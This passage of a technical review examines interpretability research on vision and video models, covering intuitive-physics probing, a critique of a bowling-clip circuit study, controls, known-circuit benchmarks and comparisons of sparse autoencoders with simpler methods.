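Probes could no longer detect plausibility after two or three rounds of repeated probing in this model, compared with 7 to 15 rounds in the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 Large. Both studies found that the representations of plausibility and motion direction were close to perpendicular. Alam measured an angle of 90°, which is what two unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions would give.

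### Other objectives, benchmarks and depths

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared models trained to predict representations (V-JEPA), reconstruct pixels (VideoMAE) and generate video from noise (LTX-Video). They used two harder benchmarks:

- IntPhys 2 groups its clips into scenes of two possible and two impossible clips. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six.
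- Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) consists of similar-looking clips with opposite answers, and both answers have to be right. A model that can't tell the clips apart gives the same answer twice and scores zero.

The table gives the best layer for the largest version of each model. The attentive probe receives every token and has its own self-attention layer, while the linear probe receives the average of the tokens.

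| Model | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9% | 94.4% | 38.6% | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2% | 92.5% | 36.6% | 58.8% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 91.9% | 31.4% | 73.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0% | 89.9% | 51.0% | 58.8% |
| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 83.0% | 49.7% | 48.4% |

No training objective is consistently best. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) notes that earlier tests without probes favoured models that predict representations over those that predict pixels. But VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, scores highest on IntPhys 2 with an attentive probe. This lead is uncertain because the test set has only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs. On MVP, the choice of probe affects scores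 more than the choice of model.

Punzo and colleagues ran controls that the other studies lack. Shuffling the frames lowered the attentive probes' scores on MVP by 14 to 49 points, and repeating a single frame lowered them by 72 to 84 points, so these probes depend on change over time. On IntPhys 2, however, shuffling made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1's scores with either the linear or the attentive probe, so whatever those probes detect doesn't depend on the order of events. Retraining the attentive probes on random labels lowered their MVP scores to 17% or less, which rules out success through memorisation. This doesn't show that the encoder itself represents violations, because a probe with its own attention layer could learn to spot them from simpler features.

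*What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues, 2026), which Joseph also co-authored, reports that linear probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 stayed near chance on IntPhys 2 at every layer. This seems to conflict with the linear scores in the table, but Musa and colleagues compared clips across all scenes, where differences in setting can hide a weak signal, while Punzo and colleagues compared clips within a scene.

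The same probes identified camera movements with an average AUC above 0.9. Much of this information was available a fifth of the way through the network, and it peaked 60% to 70% of the way through.

| Study | Models | Task | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 | IntPhys | Jump at one third, peak in the middle third |
| Alam | VideoMAE-base | IntPhys | Nearly flat from layer 0 to layer 5 |
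| Punzo and colleagues | Six models | IntPhys 2, MVP | Best at half depth or later |
| Musa and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 | IntPhys 2 | Near chance throughout |
| Musa and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 | Camera motion | Peak at 60% to 70% |

In large encoders, every study that finds a plausibility signal finds it weak in the first quarter of the network and much stronger by the middle. Punzo and colleagues probed only four depths, so their results fit a jump at one third but can't confirm it. They found less of the later decline. With a small MLP probe, V-JEPA 2's MVP score rose from 51.6% at a quarter of the depth to 86.3% at the last layer. The jump at one third is therefore best treated as a finding about IntPhys and the rolling balls, and a researcher with another task should probe every layer.

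Musa and colleagues also tried steering along curves. Averaging the patch activations at each time step turns a clip into a path through activation space, and this path curves smoothly during a camera movement. They moved between two points on the path along either a straight line or a cubic spline, a smooth curve fitted through the time steps in between. The spline stayed closer to the clip's real activations at nearly every layer, but this was almost guaranteed because it was fitted to them. A fair test would be to fit the spline to every second time step and measure its distance from the activations at the others.

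#### Evidence from video generators

Generators make it easier to test whether a model uses what a probe finds, because they have a training loss to measure. *RigidBench* (2026) probed both the video generator Wan and a randomly initialised copy for the state of simulated objects. Current position and contact were much easier to read than motion. Removing the directions aligned with position raised Wan's loss far more than two control removals did. This is better causal evidence than a change in a probe's output, but it concerns position, not motion.

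Probing the input is another control. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that a linear probe can tell plausible from implausible videos using a generator's internal states. According to *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, the same kind of probe did no better than chance on the compressed video the generator works on. The generator's layers must therefore have made the information easier to read.

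### A strike and a gutter ball

Chereddy studied one pair of bowling clips in ViViT-B, one where the ball hits the pins and one where it rolls into the gutter. The model labels both "bowling", with scores of 17.0 and 16.5, and has no class for the outcome. Chereddy claims that the model still computes the outcome internally, with attention heads gathering evidence and MLPs composing it into a concept of success.

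The argument starts from the difference between the two clips' activations at each layer. The length of this difference vector grows from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer, which Chereddy interprets as the model amplifying a "success" signal. But every layer adds to the residual stream, so the difference between any two clips may grow in this way. Comparing two strikes filmed in different alleys would provide a baseline.

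Chereddy then zeroed the 313 tokens that contributed most to the "bowling" score. The score fell by only 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the gutter ball, which shows that ViViT can recognise bowling without those tokens. Chereddy takes this as evidence that a separate circuit handles the outcome, but the result doesn't show that, because the experiment didn't measure what happened to the supposed outcome signal.

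#### The claimed division of labour

The main experiment copied the output of one attention or MLP block from the strike run into the gutter run. If D is the original difference between the clips at layer 11 and P is the change that the copy produces there, the study reports

recovery = (‖P‖ / ‖D‖) × sign(P · D)

| Layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 57.5% |
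| 6 | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| 7 | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 43.4% |

The MLP figure is higher in six of the seven layers, by 6.6 points on average, and lower in layer 10. This small gap is weak evidence for two different roles, and a single pair of clips can't show how much of it is noise.

The formula also measures the wrong thing, because it compares the sizes of two changes and uses their directions only for the sign. If D = (10, 0) and P = (1, 5), the formula gives 51%, although the copy has moved the activation only a tenth of the way towards the strike. Dividing P · D by ‖D‖² would give the correct 10%. A block that writes large vectors will therefore score highly whatever they represent. The 14 figures in the table add up to 672%. They need not add up to 100%, because early blocks affect later ones, but such a large total suggests that much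 of the measured change has little to do with the difference between the clips.

The two labels go beyond what the experiment shows. Attention gathers information in every transformer, because it is the only component that moves information between tokens. To show that the MLPs compose a concept of success, a study would have to identify what they receive and what they add.

#### What the probe reveals about the pair

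Chereddy also trained linear probes to distinguish the strike run from the gutter run, and they scored 100% from layer 0 onwards. At layer 0, the CLS token has been through only one attention step and can hardly represent whether a throw succeeded. Chereddy calls the probe a "fingerprint scanner" for superficial differences and discounts the result.

With only one clip per label, a probe can use any difference between the two, including the lighting, the bowler's clothes or the moment at which the sampled frames begin. It would score just as well if the labels were "left lane" and "right lane". The activation difference and the patching experiment use the same pair, so they are confounded by the same differences. Chereddy argues that the activation difference reflects something more abstract because it grows late in the network, but a difference in clothing could also grow with depth. Chereddy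 acknowledges in the limitations section that the circuit may depend on background details of this pair.

A single pair of clips shows which blocks carry the difference between those two recordings, and it can suggest where to look next. For example, Chereddy found an attention head in layer 10 that attends to the ball's path and then the pins in the strike clip, and to the gutter and then the standing pins in the other. It is easy to check with more clips whether that head tracks outcomes in general.

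### Controls for a study of action outcomes

The cleanest material would be rendered clips like the rolling balls, in which the alley, the bowler and the camera stay the same and only the ball's path changes. Real recordings could then show whether the finding carries over. With either kind of clip, a study of outcomes needs the following:

- Many clips of each outcome, with whole alleys held out for testing. Matched clips have to stay on the same side of the split.
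- Strike–strike and gutter–gutter pairs. The difference between a strike and a gutter ball means something only if it is larger than the usual difference between two clips with the same outcome.
- Clips that stop before the ball reaches the pins or the gutter. A probe that still predicts the result is using the ball's path or some feature of the recording.
- Single frames and shuffled frames. The last frame of a strike shows fallen pins, so a model could represent the result without representing the motion that caused it.
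- The same probe on raw pixels and on a ViViT with random weights, to show what training added.
- Patches from several other clips. Copying a block from a different strike should move the gutter run towards "strike", while copying it from another gutter ball should not. The researcher should measure this along an outcome direction estimated from separate clips.
- Random changes of the same size as each patch, so that blocks with large outputs don't appear important for that reason alone.
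- A readout that depends on the outcome. ViViT's "bowling" score doesn't, so the researcher has to train a strike-or-gutter classifier on the final layer, using other clips, and check whether patching an earlier block changes its answer.

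## Whether vision needs methods of its own

Most of the controls for the bowling study would also suit a language model, but others, such as holding the camera still, have no counterpart in text. Since Joseph and Nanda announced Prisma in March 2024, researchers have argued over how much vision changes interpretability work.

### The argument under the announcement

According to the announcement, interpretability research on non-language models is crucial for safety because future general AI will handle images as well as text. One commenter accepted such research as a reasonable way to diversify but objected to "crucial". The commenter thought mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so the main task was to show that it can work at all. Many countries will need fusion plants, the commenter argued, but it doesn't follow that engineers must study how to build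 them in each country. Likewise, a method that solves the problem for language should carry over to images, though researchers would need to check for extra obstacles.

Joseph mostly agreed and said the comment might change how the project is presented. Another reader replied that the field's purpose is to demystify models, and gave in-context learning (a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt) as something researchers had explained. Others doubted that researchers had explained it, and one proposed a stricter test, that a useful method should do something specific better than existing methods, at least in a test bed.

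Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, has an even stricter standard. Greenblatt defines mechanistic interpretability as building an understanding of a model from its low-level parts, and thinks it must succeed very ambitiously to be useful. Under that definition, deleting a few attention heads to stop written words in images from misleading CLIP hardly counts, however well it works, so part of the dispute is about what the term covers.

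A different commenter gave two reasons to expect that studying image models would teach researchers things that are harder to learn from text models. The practical reason is that image models are small for what they do, and some have outputs that a researcher can check exactly. For example, CLIP ViT-B/32's image encoder is smaller than GPT-2 Small, yet it classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly, while GPT-2 Small struggles to write a coherent page.

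The other reason is that images come with far fewer ready-made categories than text. Text is already divided into words, so researchers tend to pick a familiar concept and look for its circuit. But the commenter expects much of a model's skill to rest on useful categories that people have never named, and invented the word "frobnoloid" for them. Researchers who study images have to deal with these unnamed categories sooner.

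Joseph went further and suggested that language may be the special case. People have shaped language to divide the world into convenient pieces, and a model trained on it inherits those divisions. DINO, which is trained without text, may divide images differently, which could make it harder to understand but also freer of human biases. Joseph described these ideas as intuitions that still needed to be stated formally.

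### What has carried over

Later work mostly supports the sceptic's view that language-model methods transfer to vision. Hooks, activation patching, edge attribution and sparse autoencoders run on ViTs with modest changes. Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, was surprised that one early image autoencoder "just worked" without new techniques and with about a thousandth of the training data usual for language models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* concludes that methods for language models extend to models of images and text with moderate adjustments.

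Findings from language models transfer less reliably than methods, so researchers can reuse a tool but can't assume that the same layers matter. The survey describes studies that traced factual recall in language models to MLPs in the middle layers. When researchers applied the same kind of tracing to text-to-image generators, they found visual concepts such as artistic style spread across the layers of the denoising network, though they could localise these concepts in the text encoder. In probing studies, the upper layers of language models mostly encode abstract meaning, whereas the middle layers of multimodal models seem better at capturing how image and text relate.

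Vision also needed new experimental material. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes slow progress in interpreting multimodal models to the lack of good ways to corrupt an image. Inpainted image pairs have since filled much of that gap without changing what patching does.

### Features without names

The case for separate methods is stronger for naming what a model's internal vectors represent. Names taken from ImageNet's classes or CLIP's captions can only cover concepts that someone chose to include. According to the survey, text explanations of these vectors mostly concern simple concepts such as colour and location, and it is unclear whether they could capture something like a physical law.

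A larger vocabulary of labels helps, but it can still miss some of what an image contains. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) examined which of a language model's sparse features represent an image after an adapter passes it in. The image encoder's output matched the language model's middle and late layers better than its early ones, although the adapter feeds into the first layer. Using these features gives researchers thousands of ready-made labels, but anything the language model has no feature for ends up in the reconstruction error or under the nearest available label.

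Having a word for something also doesn't mean the model represents it. Rudman reports that the image encoders in multimodal models place geometrically different shapes in the same region of their representation space, and that the models score close to zero at counting the sides of abstract shapes. Even if an encoder treats pentagons and heptagons alike, a latent could still get the label "heptagon" from a caption list that includes the word.

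#### Verifying a feature nobody has named

Researchers have already verified at least one unfamiliar feature. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to a pattern that had no common name, so the researchers named them after their own description of it. They checked that description against synthetic patterns and the weights, without relying on any list of labels.

Sparse latents would allow a similar approach on a larger scale. A researcher can show people some images that activate a latent and some that don't, then ask them to sort 20 new images, half of which activate it. Someone who guesses each image at random gets 17 or more right only about 0.13% of the time, so a person who does that well has grasped the category, even if they can't describe it. Across 1,000 latents, though, one or two would pass by luck, so each success should be checked with a second set of images.

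The sorting test can't confirm a feature that people can't see. Replacing the person with another neural network doesn't solve this, because a large enough network can learn to predict almost any activation, including a meaningless one. It is better to vary measurable properties of an image, such as contrast, angle or depth, and look for a simple formula that predicts the latent on new images. Studies of motion in V-JEPA 2 did this with speed and direction, although the researchers chose those variables in advance.

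Neither test shows that the model uses the feature. To show that, the researcher has to change the latent and check whether the output changes as predicted. This is easier with image generators, because the result is a picture. *Case Study: Interpreting, Manipulating, and Controlling CLIP* (Daujotas, 2024) starts from the premise that prompting gives limited control over such generators, even though CLIP represents a great deal about images. A user who can increase a latent's activation and look at the result doesn't need a word for the feature. But the generator may add details of its own, so the user has to try several different starting images to see which effects are consistent.

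Joseph proposes going beyond single features and describing the whole mapping between words and images as a continuous surface that researchers could edit. Joseph's example is a generator that always added salads to pictures of women. Editing one "salad" latent may remove salads everywhere, but the aim is to remove only the link between salads and women. Joseph hasn't said how to estimate such a surface, so the idea doesn't yet provide a way to verify a feature.

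### Models with a known circuit

A circuit-finding method is easiest to judge on a model whose circuit is already known. Language researchers have several resources for testing these methods, but vision transformers seem to have no established equivalent of any of them. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, and Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny models made this way. InterpBench contains transformers trained so that swapping the activations of chosen components has the effect a known algorithm predicts. MIB compares circuit-finding methods on shared tasks.

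The commenter's examples of image models with checkable outputs don't fill this gap. One is an image autoencoder, whose correct output is its input. Another is a network that stores a single 3D scene and returns the colour at any position. A researcher can build the scene in modelling software, train the network on pictures of it, and look up the correct colour at every position.

Some measurements are more meaningful when the correct output is known exactly. If the true red value at a point is 0.8 and a component changes the network's output from 0.9 to 0.8, the component has removed an error of 0.1. But if an attention head lowers a classifier's "zebra" score by 0.4, nobody can say whether 0.4 was the right amount. Even so, knowing the correct output doesn't reveal the circuit, because two networks can return the same correct colours through different computations.

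Vision does have good ground truth about its inputs. In dSprites, the dataset behind some of Prisma's toy models, every image comes with the exact shape, size, rotation and position of its object. Researchers made it to study disentanglement, the search for representations that keep such properties separate. With these values, one can test whether a dictionary has found "rotation" without asking anyone to judge a picture. In a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph wondered how far work on sparse autoencoders and circuits repeats that older research, but noted that the older field had paid little attention to controlling or auditing models.

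The closest thing to a compiled vision model is a copy of InceptionV1's curve detectors in which researchers set every weight by hand. It covers one family of detectors in a convolutional network, so it can't be used to test tools for attention heads.

#### What a compiled ViT could test

A small ViT with a known circuit would not be hard to write. Take an image of 49 solid patches, each red or blue, and ask whether most of them are red. The patch embedding writes 1 for red and 0 for blue. One attention head lets the CLS token attend equally to all 49 patches, so the token receives k/49 when k patches are red. One MLP unit computes

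output = max(0, k/49 − 24/49)

which is positive only if at least 25 patches are red. The true circuit is a single path from the patches through that head and that unit to the output.

The builder could add a second head that copies the same average to a part of the residual stream that no later component reads. A probe would find the answer there, but a circuit-finding method should leave that head out. A third head could carry a duplicate signal that the model does use. This would test how the method handles redundancy, which is the suspected source of Vi-CD's instability.

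Such a model would test only what happens after recognition, because nobody knows how to write weights that turn pixels into "ear" or "snout". That step is the biggest difference between a vision model and a language model, which receives its words as separate symbols. The approach behind InterpBench could test more, because the network would learn its own ear detector while training forced it to combine ears and snouts according to a fixed plan. Lepori and colleagues took a step toward this when they used losses to encourage a two-stage structure in their same-or-different models.

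### Comparisons with simpler methods

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Foundation Models Support the Lofty Goals of Model Editing?* argues that a mechanistic account lets researchers edit a model in ways that saliency maps and probes do not. This matters only if the edits work better than edits made without such an account. But the survey reports that sparse autoencoders are worse than supervised methods at controlling models, and that their value for multimodal models still needs testing.

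The vision studies covered so far contain several direct comparisons, though their authors seldom made them the main point.

| Task and measure | Method based on model internals | Alternative | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a concept in LLaVA without other damage | Sparse latent | Difference in means | 52.5% against 33.3% |
| Resisting written words, Materzyńska and colleagues' dataset | 495 latents removed | Defense-Prefix, a learned token | 79% against 83% |
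| Resisting written words, PAINT | 495 latents removed | Defense-Prefix | 67% against 66% |
| Separating real objects from spurious cues (AUC) | One latent removed per class | SpuFix | 0.904 against 0.917 |
| Sorting CelebA faces, worst group | Latents removed | Selected neurons removed | 86.7% against 80.6% |
| Assigning pixels to object or background | CLIP's output split by patch | Raw attention map | 75.2% against 65.7% |
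| Recognising actions from DINOv2 | Probe on sparse latents | Probe on raw activations | 19.1% against 17.4% |

The latents win most clearly against mostly weak alternatives, such as raw attention and single neurons. They perform about as well as methods designed for the task, such as Defense-Prefix and SpuFix, or slightly worse. Difference in means is the exception, but that comparison used one steering strength for each method. The gain in recognising actions is small and doesn't depend on learned decoder directions.

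The table also omits the methods a practitioner would probably try first. To remove a shortcut, the researchers used labelled images to choose latents or a threshold. They could have used the same labels to retrain CLIP's final classifier on an equal number of images from each group. To detect a concept, they could have trained a linear probe. If a probe trained on 200 labelled images matches a dictionary trained on millions of patches, the dictionary is hard to justify for that task.

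A dictionary's main advantage should be in finding things nobody thought to label. One could test this by planting a shortcut, such as a faint watermark on 90% of the training photographs of one class, and giving two groups of analysts the same amount of time to find it. One group would have sparse latents, and the other would have attribution maps and a list of misclassified images. Repeating this with many planted shortcuts, and with some models that have none, would show how often each group finds the shortcut and how often it reports one that isn't there.

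Greenblatt suggests a stricter measure of explanations. The researcher replaces part of a model with what a human-readable explanation predicts, then asks how much training a model would need to match the altered model's performance. Suppose the replacement lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%, and the original model reached 70% after a tenth of its training. The explanation then accounts for only 10% of the training compute, although it keeps seven eighths of the accuracy. Greenblatt would bet against mild changes to sparse autoencoders yielding short explanations that account for more than 75% of the training compute. The measure would also suit vision, where a model's easy early gains can make a partial explanation look nearly complete.

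### What became of the open problems

Joseph and Nanda ended their announcement with a long list of problems, from exercises for beginners to research projects. Later work has made progress on many of them.

| Problem on the 2024 list | State of the answer |
|---|---|
| Separate mixed neurons with sparse autoencoders | Largely done. Public dictionaries cover every layer of base-size CLIP and DINO, and raters find latents clearer than neurons. |
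| Find out what register tokens store | Partly answered. DINOv2's registers have latents for whole-image properties such as lighting and motion blur. |
| Find specialised heads like those in CLIP | Done for several other models, but later results question how specialised heads are. |
| Find the full circuit for cats and dogs | Partly answered. Vi-CD finds small circuits for single classes, without explaining what each connection does. |
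| Trace how patches inform the CLS token | Answered for written text in CLIP, but not in general. |
| Look for visual reasoning circuits | Partly answered by the two-stage comparison of objects in fine-tuned models. |
| Explain how video transformers represent time | Partly answered. V-JEPA 2 encodes speed and direction, but how it uses them is unclear. |
| Try a tuned lens on ViTs | Unsettled. It seldom helped on image tokens inside language models. |
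| Compare CLIP's interpretability with a plain ViT's | Unsettled. |

Joseph and Nanda describe the last problem as an unproven intuition. The idea is that CLIP might learn cleaner features because captions are more precise than class names. Kim and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their circuits were more faithful for the supervised ViT than for CLIP, but faithfulness doesn't show which model's features are easier to understand.

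Another question on the list is whether vision models have induction heads. In a language model, these heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Patches have no fixed order and can attend in every direction, so "followed" has no obvious meaning in an image. A possible counterpart would be a head that fills in a hidden tile of a repeating pattern by looking at what lies beside a matching tile elsewhere. It would make sense to look for one in models trained to reconstruct hidden patches, because classifying an image seldom requires that kind of copying.

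The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) called for the field to expand to vision, clarify its concepts and set standards. The field has expanded faster than it has set standards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. Most of the progress on Prisma's list has been in splitting networks. Describing the parts still depends heavily on borrowed words, and without models whose circuits are known, researchers can check a description only against the behaviour it was meant to explain.
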